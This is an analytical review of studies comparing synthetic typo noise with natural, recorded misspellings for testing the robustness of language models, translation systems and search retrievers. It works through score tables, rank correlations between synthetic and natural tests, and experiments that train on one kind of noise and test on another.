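Two programs with the same nominal error rate can corrupt different numbers of words. MulTypo, the generator by Zhao and colleagues, sets its rate by the number of typos, and one word can receive several. In a long text whose words all had the same length, 70 typos per hundred words would fall on only about 57 different words. A program that inserts recorded misspellings normally replaces each word once, so 70 replacements per hundred words would affect 70 words. The gap would be small at 10 errors per hundred words, because hardly any word would get two typos.

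An error dictionary may also have too few entries to reach the target error rate. WikiTypo has only 9,370 pairs for English and 3,300 for Hindi, so it would have trouble supplying errors for 70% of the words in an ordinary passage.

Matching the share of misspelled words isn't enough either, because a mistake in "not" can matter more than one in "the", and two edits usually make a word harder to recognize than one. The closest match would keep the word, position and edit operation the same and vary only the new letter. For example, a researcher could compare "definately", a common misspelling of "definitely", with "definotely", which uses "o" because it is next to "i" on the keyboard, and "definqtely", which uses a random letter. None of the comparisons below controls the noise this closely.

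### Random, simulated and mined errors in one model

Zhao and colleagues tested gemma-3-4b-it, an open model from Google with about four billion parameters, on three kinds of noise at the same target rates: unconstrained noise from a program that ignores the keyboard layout, MulTypo's errors, and the misspellings in WikiTypo.

The comparison used English, German, French and Hindi versions of five tests. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, Belebele consists of questions about a passage, and MMMLU tests general knowledge. MGSM consists of school mathematics problems, and Flores200 tests translation. The table shows accuracy in percent for the first four and a translation score for Flores200, and higher is better for both.

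| Test and target rate | Unconstrained noise | WikiTypo | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 10% | 56.25 | 57.65 | 55.83 |
| XNLI, 40% | 48.83 | 50.20 | 49.30 |
| XNLI, 70% | 40.67 | 38.80 | 43.20 |
| Belebele, 10% | 74.83 | 73.07 | 76.58 |
| Belebele, 40% | 63.20 | 63.62 | 64.90 |
| Belebele, 70% | 56.20 | 52.65 | 61.85 |
| MMMLU, 10% | 35.73 | 37.80 | 43.43 |
| MMMLU, 40% | 33.20 | 33.90 | 37.52 |
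| MMMLU, 70% | 30.62 | 30.45 | 31.27 |
| MGSM, 10% | 46.90 | 53.30 | 53.80 |
| MGSM, 40% | 26.00 | 36.20 | 42.70 |
| MGSM, 70% | 12.00 | 16.40 | 38.80 |
| Flores200, 10% | 35.47 | 35.20 | 35.35 |
| Flores200, 40% | 30.16 | 28.12 | 31.39 |
| Flores200, 70% | 24.21 | 22.47 | 29.68 |

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the simulated errors from MulTypo usually do less damage than the mined errors from WikiTypo. The model scores highest under MulTypo in 12 of the 15 combinations of test and rate, and its MulTypo score lies between its scores under unconstrained noise and WikiTypo in only two. This contradicts the paper's statement that the damage from MulTypo generally lies between that from the other two, which Zhao and colleagues take as support for using MulTypo as a realistic test.

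Unconstrained noise is cruder than MulTypo but gives a better estimate of the damage from mined errors on XNLI, Belebele and MMMLU. Averaged over the three tests, the model's scores at 10% are 55.6 with unconstrained noise, 56.2 with WikiTypo's mined errors and 58.6 with MulTypo. The model scores lower with unconstrained noise than with WikiTypo in eight of the 15 combinations and higher in the other seven.

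Mathematics is the exception. At 10%, the model does equally well with MulTypo and WikiTypo, and clearly worse with unconstrained noise. At 70%, it solves 38.8% of the problems with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with WikiTypo's and 12.0% with unconstrained noise. Each score is based on about 1,000 answers, so chance could explain a difference of up to about four points, but not the 22-point gap between MulTypo and WikiTypo.

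The comparison doesn't include the model's scores on clean text, so the drop from clean to noisy text has to be estimated using another part of the study. There, three sizes of Gemma lost an average of 1.4 points to MulTypo noise at a 10% rate, across the same four languages and all the tests available in each. In the comparison above, the average of all five scores at that rate is 1.6 points lower for WikiTypo than for MulTypo, and 3.2 points lower for unconstrained noise. Adding these differences to the 1.4-point loss gives rough drops of 3.0 points for WikiTypo's mined errors and 4.6 for unconstrained noise.

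By this estimate, a test with MulTypo would show about half the damage that the mined errors do, and a test with unconstrained noise would overstate that damage by about half. The figures are uncertain because they combine results from different sets of models and mix accuracy and a translation score in one average. Most of the difference between MulTypo and WikiTypo at 10% also comes from a single test, MMMLU.

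### Numbers, changes of meaning and other confounds

MulTypo never alters numbers or number words, which are the most important words in a mathematics problem. If a program instead altered numbers as often as other words, the chance of altering at least one number in a problem with three would be 27% (1 − 0.9³) at a noise rate of 10%, and 97% (1 − 0.3³) at a rate of 70%. Some of these changes would be harmless ("thre" still means three), but if "250" becomes "25", no model can find the original answer.

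Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the unconstrained program also spared numbers, only that it ignored the keyboard layout. The documentation for the software package they released, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, lists protecting numbers as an option but doesn't describe the unconstrained program. If that program did change numbers, the very low mathematics scores in its tests would be partly due to questions that had become unanswerable.

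The package may also produce different errors from those in the experiment. According to its documentation, it can use neighbouring keys above and below the intended one, with adjustable weights, while the study's generator used only keys in the same row. Anyone repeating the comparison with the package would have to choose settings that match the study's.

Protecting numbers can't explain the whole difference between MulTypo and WikiTypo. Numbers presumably matter less for answering questions about a passage or translating a sentence, but at 70% the model still scored 9.2 points higher with MulTypo on Belebele and 7.2 points higher on Flores200.

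Some of the pairs in WikiTypo aren't misspellings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs change a word's meaning. These can change the correct answer to a question, which makes the mined errors look more harmful than genuine misspellings would be. Pairs that only change the tense probably do little harm.

Letter swaps, which seem to do less damage than wrong keys, make up 28% of MulTypo's errors but are missing from WikiTypo. MulTypo also never changes the first letter of a word.

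The error rates also make the comparison uncertain, especially at 70%. MulTypo puts several typos into some words, so it affects fewer words than its target. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many words they replaced with WikiTypo misspellings. If they replaced fewer than the target, the mined errors did more damage with fewer corrupted words, and the difference per error is larger than it appears in the table. Some of the extra damage came from corrupting more words than MulTypo did if the replacements reached the target. Both problems affect the 10% results least, and those results are also the closest to how people write.

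The comparison with mined errors, which is needed to judge whether MulTypo is realistic, used only one small model. Zhao and colleagues repeated only the comparison between MulTypo and unconstrained noise, using Qwen3-4B. Unconstrained noise again did more damage. The difference was statistically significant at all three rates for Belebele and mathematics, and at 70% for translation, but never for XNLI or MMMLU. Keyboard-based errors therefore do less damage than random ones in at least two models, though not on every task.

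### Amount against type

Náplava and colleagues found that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. They corrupted up to 30% of the words and punctuation marks in texts for analysing grammar, finding names and translating from Czech to English. They imitated several groups of writers who made different types of errors. When the amount of noise was the same, performance fell in much the same way for each group.

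The results for gemma-3-4b-it partly test this claim. The table below compares the effect of raising the error rate from 10% to 40% with the effect of changing the source of the errors at a fixed rate.

| Change | Average of XNLI, Belebele and MMMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rate raised from 10% to 40%, same source | 7 to 8 points lost | 11 to 21 points lost |
| Source changed at 10% | Up to 3.0 points | Up to 6.9 points |
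| Source changed at 40% | Up to 2.2 points | Up to 16.7 points |
| Source changed at 70% | Up to 4.8 points | Up to 26.8 points |

On the three choice tests, the amount of error clearly matters more than its source. In mathematics, the source matters about as much as the amount at 40%, though protecting numbers from errors may account for much of that.

Náplava and colleagues' finding also does not cover uniform random noise, because all their error mixes came from the same program and imitated human writers. Some types of error made a large difference when tested alone. Putting a whole text into lower case reduced the F1 for finding names from 0.83 or more to about 0.5 in English and Czech, where capital letters are a strong clue to a name. In German, which capitalizes all nouns, F1 fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. Removing all accents from informal Czech lowered translation scores by about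 10 BLEU points.

How much the amount of error matters also depends on the range a researcher considers. Going from 10 to 40% is a much bigger change than going from 2 to 6%, the range suggested earlier for ordinary users. If losses on the choice tests grew linearly, going from 2 to 6% would lower scores by only about one point. Within that range, changing the source of the errors could matter just as much as changing their amount.

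Náplava and colleagues also tested their translation model on 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into the website reverso.net. Each sentence has a version corrected by hand and a human translation into English. The model scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals, a drop of 7.6 points, or 15% of the clean score. This directly measures the damage done by users' own errors, without an error dictionary. But the test did not include a third version, with synthetic noise added to the corrected sentences at the same error rate, so it can't compare the two kinds of error side by side. The sentences are publicly available, so that version could still be made and tested.

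### Errors in the instruction

People also misspell the instructions they give a model. In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) corrupted the instruction but left the text to be translated clean. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 passages for each of three language pairs.

One of the study's generators substitutes letters uniformly at random. Another combines random typos with confusions documented among native speakers and learners of English, and turns "Translate this" into "Tranzlate dhiss". The study calls these errors natural, but a program made them, and none of the study's errors were recorded from real users.

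To compare errors of different kinds, they measured how similar each corrupted instruction was to the original, using a small language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They then calculated the correlation between this similarity and translation quality:

| Errors in the instruction | Correlation with translation quality |
|---|---|
| Uniform random substitutions | 0.77 |
| Spelling as it sounds | 0.75 |
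| Documented confusions and typos | 0.49 |
| Simplified phrases | 0.18 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that uniform errors affect quality most, but they base this on a correlation, which measures how closely quality follows similarity rather than how much the errors lower quality. The uniform generator corrupted up to 100% of characters and the more realistic spelling generator at most 40%, and a wider range of damage usually produces a higher correlation. The language model that measured similarity may also recognize familiar misspellings, so two instructions with the same similarity could contain different numbers of errors.

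The result for instructions spelled as they sound is harder to reconcile with the idea that human-like errors are mild, because these spellings correlated with quality about as strongly as uniform noise did. They were added to the documented confusions, however, so the result may only reflect a larger number of mistakes. The effect also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. For one short instruction, the documented confusions had almost no correlation with quality (−0.01), while uniform errors had a correlation of 0.68.

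The automatic quality scores fell mostly because the models increasingly added explanations, repeated the source text or answered in the wrong language, rather than because the translations themselves got worse. Choosing a different clean instruction usually mattered more than adding realistic spelling errors. Some models translated correctly even when the instruction was unreadable to people, because the names of the languages and the source text were intact.

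### The size of the loss in stronger models

The comparison with mined errors used a model that is small by current standards. Larger models lose less to simulated errors. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, four models solved school mathematics problems with MulTypo noise:

| Model | Clean | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
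| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% |

At 10% noise, GPT-5.2 lost 1.3 points. If the loss were proportional to the noise, it would be about 0.6 points at 4.5%, the rate estimated earlier for health searches. It could be somewhat larger, because the first 10% of noise lowered the score about as much as the next 30%. A loss this small is hard to measure. With 1,000 questions, if 3% of the answers change between the clean and noisy versions, the standard error of the gap is about half a point.

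Zhu and colleagues found a much larger gap for a newer model, with GPT-5.4 losing 9.3 points to keyboard noise at 10%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Zhu and colleagues used different benchmarks and a generator that only replaced letters. Together, the results show that for strong models, the choice of test can change the estimated damage about sevenfold at the same nominal rate.

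GPT-5.2 also had more trouble on IFEval, a different task that checks whether an answer meets explicit requirements, such as including a certain keyword. At 70%, GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.4% to 52.9%, a bigger loss than Llama-3-8B's. Typos can alter the words that the checking program looks for, so a model that reproduces a misspelled keyword could fail.

Members of the research team also judged whether 45 prompts from six benchmarks kept their meaning and all the key information. They said yes for 88.3% at the 10% rate, 76.7% at 40% and 63.3% at 70%. GPT-5.2's mathematics score fell by only 5.8 points at the highest rate, so it evidently solved many problems that would have looked badly damaged to a reader. Keeping the numbers intact probably helped, since a model can often recover a misspelled noun but not a missing quantity.

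None of these results for strong models includes recorded errors. If mined errors did about twice as much damage as MulTypo's, as in the rough estimate for gemma-3-4b-it, GPT-5.2 would lose one or two points at realistic rates. But that ratio comes from a much weaker model, and a stronger one may be better at inferring the intended word from context.

### Scores that change for other reasons

A model can understand a noisy text and still score lower on it. Zhao and colleagues limited answers to mathematics problems to 200 tokens, though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model that uses some of those tokens to restate or correct a noisy question may be cut off before it reaches the answer. If one kind of noise leads to longer answers than another, it will look more harmful.

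Noise can also raise a score. *Adding typos made Haiku's accuracy go up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code for one task, and its scores rose because it changed this format about 20% of the time as the typos increased. On two benchmarks without programming tasks, its scores fell with more typos.

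Joshi and colleagues compared the effects of random letter edits, words replaced by others that sound alike, and missing words in health-related text. In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. Missing words did more harm than either of the other two changes.

Sound-alike words are closer to human real-word errors than random edits are, but the program took the first match from a word database and produced forms that people seldom write, such as "inna" for "in". Sound-alikes and typos gave similar results, but the program replaced at most 30% of words with sound-alikes, while typos affected up to 50%, so their effects might differ at equal rates. Performance improved in 38 comparisons, 34 of which involved the same model, GPT. The way GPT answers could explain these improvements better than any benefit from the errors.

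### Whether models have already met these errors

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle MulTypo and WikiTypo errors better than unconstrained noise because similar errors appeared in their pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Schmidtová and colleagues explain their results the same way. The idea is plausible, since web pages contain many common misspellings, but neither study tested it.

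In 13 of the 15 combinations, gemma-3-4b-it scored lower with the recorded errors in WikiTypo than with the simulated ones in MulTypo. If the damage depended mainly on exposure, recorded errors should do the least, because people made them and probably made many of them elsewhere on the web. The pairs that change a word's meaning may account for some of this result. Exposure could still help with the genuine misspellings in WikiTypo, but the experiment doesn't separate them from the other pairs.

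Belinkov and Bisk trained their French model only on edited TED transcripts, which presumably contain few misspellings, and it too did better with natural errors than with keyboard errors. The natural errors corrupted a smaller share of words, which is enough to explain that result without prior exposure. In the newer comparison, MulTypo's errors could likewise be easier to handle even if the model had never seen any of them, because MulTypo leaves numbers and first letters unchanged and makes frequent swaps.

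A proper test would compare common and rare misspellings of the same words. For example, "definately" is common on the web and "definotely" is rare, although both replace the second "i" in "definitely". A researcher could collect a few thousand such pairs, count how often each spelling occurs in an open model's training data, and put both versions into the same questions. If exposure during training matters, the common spelling should do less harm, and its advantage should grow with its frequency. Because a tokenizer may split the two spellings differently, the researcher would also have to compare pairs with equal numbers of tokens.

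## Whether synthetic and natural tests rank models alike

A test can rank models correctly even if it gets the size of every loss wrong. If synthetic noise lowers every model's score by twice as many points as natural errors do, the same model still loses the least. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested four versions of a dense retriever, a search program that turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match. Simulated typos in random words lowered the basic version's score on one dataset from 28.1 to 15.1. When the typos were only in phrases that the question shared with the right passage, the score fell to 10.5. The loss grew by about a third, but the four versions stayed in the same order.

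Both of those tests used simulated typos, so they don't show whether natural errors would leave the models in the same order. A test can also estimate the average loss correctly but rank the models incorrectly, if it overstates the loss for some models and understates it for others.

### Measuring agreement

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two rankings of the same models agree. Each model gets a rank in each test, starting with 1 for the best, and *d* is the difference between its two ranks. For *n* models without ties:

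ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If two tests rank four models the same way except that the top two are swapped, the sum of d² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compares machine-written benchmarks with human-written ones, and gives more weight to rank correlation because people often use benchmarks to compare models. One of its machine-written benchmarks was so easy that the models' scores hardly differed, and its rank correlation (ρ) was only 0.753. A typo test with very little noise could have a similar problem, because every model's score would barely drop.

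The order also depends on which number a researcher ranks by. Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems that translate Czech into English, and their BLEU scores with natural errors give a different order for each measure:

| System | Clean | Natural errors | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 15.79 | 60.8% |
| char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 14.29 | 55.6% |
| Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 17.77 | 59.9% |

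Nematus has the best noisy score, partly because it started almost four points ahead on clean text, but it also has the largest absolute gap. By relative gap it comes second, behind char2char. The noisy score mixes general quality with robustness, while the absolute gap favours weak models, which have fewer points to lose. The relative gap avoids that bias, but by that measure a fall from 30 to 15 is no worse than a fall from 10 to 5. The noisy score is the one that matters to someone who just wants the best translations of misspelled text.

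### Three translation systems

The three systems read text differently. Nematus splits words into pieces, char2char reads single characters, and charCNN builds a representation of each word from its letters. Belinkov and Bisk's keyboard test ranks them very differently from natural errors in Czech, but not in German:

| System | Czech, keyboard | Czech, natural | German, keyboard | German, natural |
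|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 7.13 | 10.20 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 2.88 | 11.42 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 1.41 | 11.88 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

In Czech, keyboard errors and natural errors rank the systems in opposite orders. Anyone who used the keyboard test to choose a Czech system would pick charCNN, which did worst with natural errors. Swapping letters and scrambling the middles of words both gave the same Czech ranking as keyboard errors, so several synthetic tests can produce the same ranking even when it differs from the natural one.

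The other two measures give less extreme results in Czech:

| Systems ranked by | ρ, Czech | ρ, German |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy score | −1 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 1 |
| Relative gap | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With only three systems, these correlations are weak evidence. Three systems can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated rankings will match exactly one time in six and be exact opposites just as often. The Czech scores with natural errors lie within 1.7 points of each other on a test of about 1,000 sentences, and Belinkov and Bisk give no confidence intervals. They trained charCNN on TED talks, the same kind of text as the test, but used ready-made versions of the other two systems, so some of the differences may come from the training data.

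The amount of noise could explain the Czech reversal without any difference between keyboard and natural errors. The keyboard program changed every word, while the error dictionary changed 51% of the Czech words, leaving a system that is good at clean text with plenty to work on. Suppose each system's score fell in a straight line as keyboard noise spread from none of the words to all of them. If *r* is the share of words affected, Nematus and charCNN would have equal scores when:

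29.65 − 28.24r = 25.99 − 18.86r, so r ≈ 0.39

If scores fell in a straight line as noise increased, Nematus would lead at noise rates below 39% and charCNN at higher rates. Real scores don't fall that way, so 39% is a rough guess, but one noise generator can clearly give opposite rankings at different rates.

This also makes agreement at realistic error rates weaker evidence than it seems. When only 2 to 6% of words contain errors, noisy scores stay close to clean scores, so any two typo tests tend to agree because both mostly reproduce the clean ranking. A synthetic test is useful for choosing a model only if it predicts the natural ranking better than the clean scores do.

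### Nine models on WikiTypo

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues ranked nine models by their average gap across three tasks and six languages. Five are versions of Google's mT5, with 300 million to 13 billion parameters. Two, mBERT and XLM-R, are smaller and older. The other two, Falcon-7B and BLOOM-7B, produce text one token at a time, as chatbots do. The largest mT5 came first, with an average gap of 2.27 points, while Falcon came eighth with 3.67 and BLOOM last with 4.27. The researchers conclude that models like Falcon and BLOOM are more vulnerable to noise, especially when they have to find names.

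That overall ranking combines results on mined errors with results on the simulated keyboard errors used in the name-finding task. BLOOM ranks last because of the simulated errors, which lowered its score by 8.3 points. In the inference task, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, the errors were mined, and BLOOM's score fell by 5.38 points on average, less than XLM-R's (6.12) or mBERT's (6.47).

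The models' averages also cover different languages, because BLOOM doesn't support German or Turkish, and Falcon has no results for Hindi or Turkish. The table below uses only English, Spanish and French, which all nine models cover.

| Model | Gap in inference, mined errors | Gap in finding names, simulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| mT5-13B | 4.44 | 2.30 |
| Falcon-7B | 5.56 | 5.00 |
| BLOOM-7B | 5.67 | 8.32 |
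| mT5-3B | 5.68 | 2.94 |
| mT5-300M | 6.04 | 2.22 |
| mT5-1B | 6.21 | 2.42 |
| mT5-580M | 7.11 | 2.35 |
| XLM-R | 7.31 | 3.63 |
| mBERT | 8.46 | 4.27 |

The two columns are almost uncorrelated (ρ = 0.02). Falcon and BLOOM rank second and third with mined errors but are the bottom two with simulated ones.

The results don't show that the simulator caused this disagreement, because the task changed along with the errors. Falcon and BLOOM may be bad at labelling names in noisy text. Even the two tasks with mined errors, inference and sorting requests by purpose, agree poorly, with a ρ of 0.20 over the same three languages. However, the gaps in sorting requests were at most one point, so chance probably decided much of that order. Running the inference task again with the keyboard simulator would separate the effect of the errors from that of the task.

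Part of mT5's lead also comes from using absolute gaps. In finding names, mT5-13B lost 1.94 points and mBERT lost 3.87, averaged over five languages. But mBERT started from an F1 of 90.2 and mT5-13B from 45.2, so each lost 4.3% of its clean score. BLOOM is still last by this measure, losing 14%. The same problem affects the smallest mT5 in the inference task. Averaged over all six languages, its gap of 4.48 points was the second smallest of the nine models, but its accuracy on the noisy text, 64.6%, was the lowest.

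### Search queries that people mistyped

The best evidence that a synthetic test can rank models correctly comes from web search. In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) introduced DL-Typo, a set of 60 misspelled queries that people typed into AOL's search engine, each with a corrected version. They took the queries from the Webis spelling corpus and judged by hand which passages were relevant to each.

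They tested nine retrievers on these queries and on 6,975 queries from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, each with one simulated typo. BM25 is an older method that matches words. ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2 are dense retrievers with elaborate training but no special treatment of typos. The other six use either BERT, which splits words into pieces, or CharacterBERT, which builds each word from its characters. Each of these two models was trained in three ways. One is ordinary training, another adds simulated typos to the training queries, and the third, self-teaching, also trains the retriever to score passages for a misspelled query as it does for the clean one.

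Both measures in the table run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the results. The simulated test uses MRR@10, which depends on the position of the first relevant passage, and DL-Typo uses nDCG@10, which depends on all the relevant passages in the top ten.

| Retriever | Simulated typos | Real typos | Real queries, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.263 | 0.473 | 0.706 |
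| CharacterBERT, typo training | 0.251 | 0.443 | 0.713 |
| BERT, self-teaching | 0.228 | 0.433 | 0.725 |
| BERT, typo training | 0.215 | 0.408 | 0.737 |
| ANCE | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.606 |
| TCT-ColBERTv2 | 0.199 | 0.310 | 0.650 |
| CharacterBERT | 0.159 | 0.297 | 0.716 |
| BERT | 0.136 | 0.283 | 0.722 |
| BM25 | 0.095 | 0.212 | 0.527 |

The nine retrievers rank in the same order on simulated typos as on real ones (ρ = 1). Scores on the corrected queries predict the order on real typos much less well (ρ = 0.27), so testing with simulated typos provides information that testing with clean queries doesn't. Simulated and real typos also give nearly the same order when the retrievers are ranked by relative gap instead of raw score (ρ = 0.97).

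However, the way Zhuang and Zuccon chose the queries made agreement more likely. They picked 15 queries for each of four kinds of error (an extra letter, a missing letter, swapped letters and a wrong letter) to match the types of typo their generator makes. A misspelling such as "nacherly" for "naturally" would not fit any of these groups. DL-Typo therefore contains natural errors, but not in their natural proportions. The two tests also had similar amounts of noise, assuming that most of the real queries contain a single typo.

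Some places in the ranking are uncertain too. The top four retrievers don't differ significantly on the 60 real queries. Zhuang and Zuccon judged only passages that seven of the retrievers had returned near the top. This left unjudged 20 to 30% of the top ten results from the other two, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2. The score counts unjudged passages as irrelevant, so these two may deserve higher places.

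Later studies used DL-Typo in the same way. Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) trained ten retrievers in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, and the rankings on simulated and real typos correlate at ρ = 0.95. Scores on clean queries again predict almost nothing about the ranking on real typos. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024) compared seven retrievers in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, and the two rankings differ only in that two retrievers tied on simulated typos but not on real ones. All three studies rely on the same 60 queries and many of the same training methods, so their results aren't independent confirmations.

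In Tasawong and colleagues' results, the simulated and real rankings differ only among retrievers with similar scores. Three of their BERT retrievers, each trained on typos by a different method, scored 0.227, 0.234 and 0.237 with simulated typos. With real typos they scored 0.398, 0.387 and 0.392, so the lowest scorer became the highest. The simulated test reliably separated retrievers trained on typos from those that weren't, but it didn't predict which of these three would score highest on real typos.

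*Word Shape Matters* (2020), a study of translation models, warns that a model trained on synthetic noise may do well on a test with similar noise without being robust in general. Similarly, if a comparison included retrievers trained on simulated typos from different generators, a synthetic test could favour those trained with the same generator as the test.

The same comparison has not been made for newer retrievers. Hagen, Scells and Potthast (2024), in *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models*, tested five systems, including OpenAI's Ada v2 and a retriever based on the seven-billion-parameter language model Mistral. Typos changed query representations least in CharacterBERT with self-teaching, which has only 104 million parameters. But all the typos were synthetic. DL-Typo is public, so a researcher could run the same five systems on it with little extra work.

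### Translating social media posts

In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared four translation systems on synthetic noise and on posts mainly from Twitter. The systems were OPUS, a family of small models, each for one language pair; NLLB, a larger model for about 200 languages; Tower, a seven-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation; and GPT-3.5.

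For the synthetic test, Peters and Martins corrupted 10 to 100% of the words and estimated how many COMET points each system would lose if every word contained an error. COMET is a score from a neural network trained to judge translations. The posts in the natural test came with hand-cleaned versions but no reference translations, so Peters and Martins had another network rate the translations of the original and cleaned posts, and took the difference. The table shows the losses for German into English. The two columns use different scales, so only the order of the systems is comparable.

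| System | Keyboard errors in every word | Original posts instead of cleaned ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.17 | 1.32 |
| Tower | 29.49 | 2.18 |
| NLLB | 20.17 | 2.70 |
| OPUS | 64.46 | 4.04 |

GPT-3.5 ranks first and OPUS last in both tests, by wide margins, but Tower and NLLB swap places, which gives a ρ of 0.8. For this language pair, NLLB also did better than Tower on swapped, missing and doubled letters, though only barely on doubled letters. From English into German, the order of the two models in the synthetic test depended on the kind of noise. NLLB again did better on keyboard errors, but Tower did better on the other three kinds, as it did on the posts.

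Like other social media text, the posts contain more than typing errors. The people who cleaned them changed only 6.9 to 8.9% of the words, far below the synthetic rates. The result for Tower and NLLB also depends on the measure. When Peters and Martins counted the words shared by the translations of the original and cleaned posts, NLLB looked slightly more stable than Tower for German into English.

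Peters and Martins would have preferred a collection of noisy sentences with hand-corrected versions and reference translations, but they knew of none. The Czech sentences that Náplava and colleagues took from reverso.net fit that description, so they could also be used for a fairer ranking test.

### A ranking test for current models

GPT-3.5 is the newest general-purpose language model in any of these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 newer open models with MulTypo but tested only one of them on recorded errors, so their results can't show whether the two kinds of noise rank models alike.

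A study that could answer the question for current chatbots would need about 20 models from several developers. With ten models, a ρ of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 0.98, by the usual approximation. With 20 models, the interval would be about 0.75 to 0.96. The real uncertainty is larger if many of the models come from the same family, because their results are likely to be similar.

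The test should use questions that people typed for their own purposes, including the errors they left uncorrected, and pair each question with a corrected copy. A program would add synthetic errors to the corrected copy, in the same words that people had mistyped. The researchers should rank the models by noisy score, gap and relative gap, and report how well the clean scores alone predict each natural ranking. They should also repeat the comparison on texts with few errors and texts with many, because the rankings may change with the noise rate.

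Each rank also needs a confidence interval. A simple method is to draw 1,000 new samples of questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, and rank the models on each sample. If a model ranks anywhere from third to ninth in most of these samples, its published rank is very uncertain.

Ranking by noisy score is the easier task. Ranking strong models by their gaps could take a very large number of questions. Suppose typos change whether an answer is correct in 3% of cases for each of two models, independently. With *N* questions, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is about:

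√(2 × 0.03 ÷ N)

The study would need 2,400 questions for a one-point difference to be twice its standard error, and about 27,000 for a difference of 0.3 points. GPT-5.2's estimated loss on mathematics problems at a realistic noise rate was about 0.6 points, so differences between the best models may well be that small. Raising the noise rate would make the differences easier to measure, but the models might rank differently at the noise rate of ordinary prompts.

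## Experiments that train on one kind of noise and test on another

In Zhuang and Zuccon's search tests, adding simulated typos to the training queries raised BERT's score on real mistyped queries from 0.283 to 0.408. Results like this offer another way to compare two kinds of noise, because if both pose the same problem for a model, training on one should also help with the other. This effect is called transfer.

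Most researchers who add noise to training data want to make a model more robust, and they compare kinds of noise only as a by-product. In translation, a program misspells words in the source sentence and leaves the correct translation unchanged, so the model learns to produce the same output from misspelled input. Sperduti and Moreo also describe a variant that appends the correct spelling of the misspelled word to the translation.

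One measure of success is how much of the lost score the training wins back:

share recovered = (noisy score after noise training − noisy score after clean training) ÷ (clean score − noisy score, both after clean training)

### Every kind of noise against every other

Belinkov and Bisk made several corrupted copies of their French training text, trained their letter-based translation model on each, and tested every model on every kind of noise. The table shows some of the BLEU scores.

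| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swapped letters | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Scrambled words | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
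| Keyboard and natural errors | 38.47 | 17.33 | 1.52 | 38.62 | 34.66 |

Training on keyboard errors raised the score on keyboard errors from 8.26 to 38.88, but the score on natural errors was 16.86, no better than the 17.42 from training on clean text. Training on natural errors gave 36.00 on natural errors but only 6.61 on keyboard errors. Keyboard training didn't improve the German and Czech models' scores on natural errors either (13.88 in German and 10.16 in Czech, compared with 14.02 and 10.20 from clean text).

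Belinkov and Bisk conclude that natural noise is very different from synthetic noise, but a model trained on one kind of synthetic noise also did poorly on another. Training on scrambled words lowered the score on synthetic keyboard errors from 8.26 to 3.11. The model seems to have learned the particular noise in its training text and little else, so its failure on natural errors doesn't show that human errors are unusual.

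Transfer can also work in only one direction. The model trained on scrambled words scored 39.46 on swapped letters, while the one trained on swapped letters scored 2.72 on scrambled words. Scrambling is harder to learn and more general because it produces many different orders of the same letters, including single swaps.

The last row shows that one model could learn both keyboard and natural errors if the training text contained both. Each sentence in that text had one kind of noise, chosen at random.

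### Memorized misspellings

The score of 36.00 on natural errors probably overstates what the model learned about human spelling. The training and test errors came from the same error dictionary, which has only a few misspellings for each listed word. The training text has 5.2 million words, so most misspellings in the test had probably appeared in training with a correct translation. The model could have learned each one as an extra vocabulary word.

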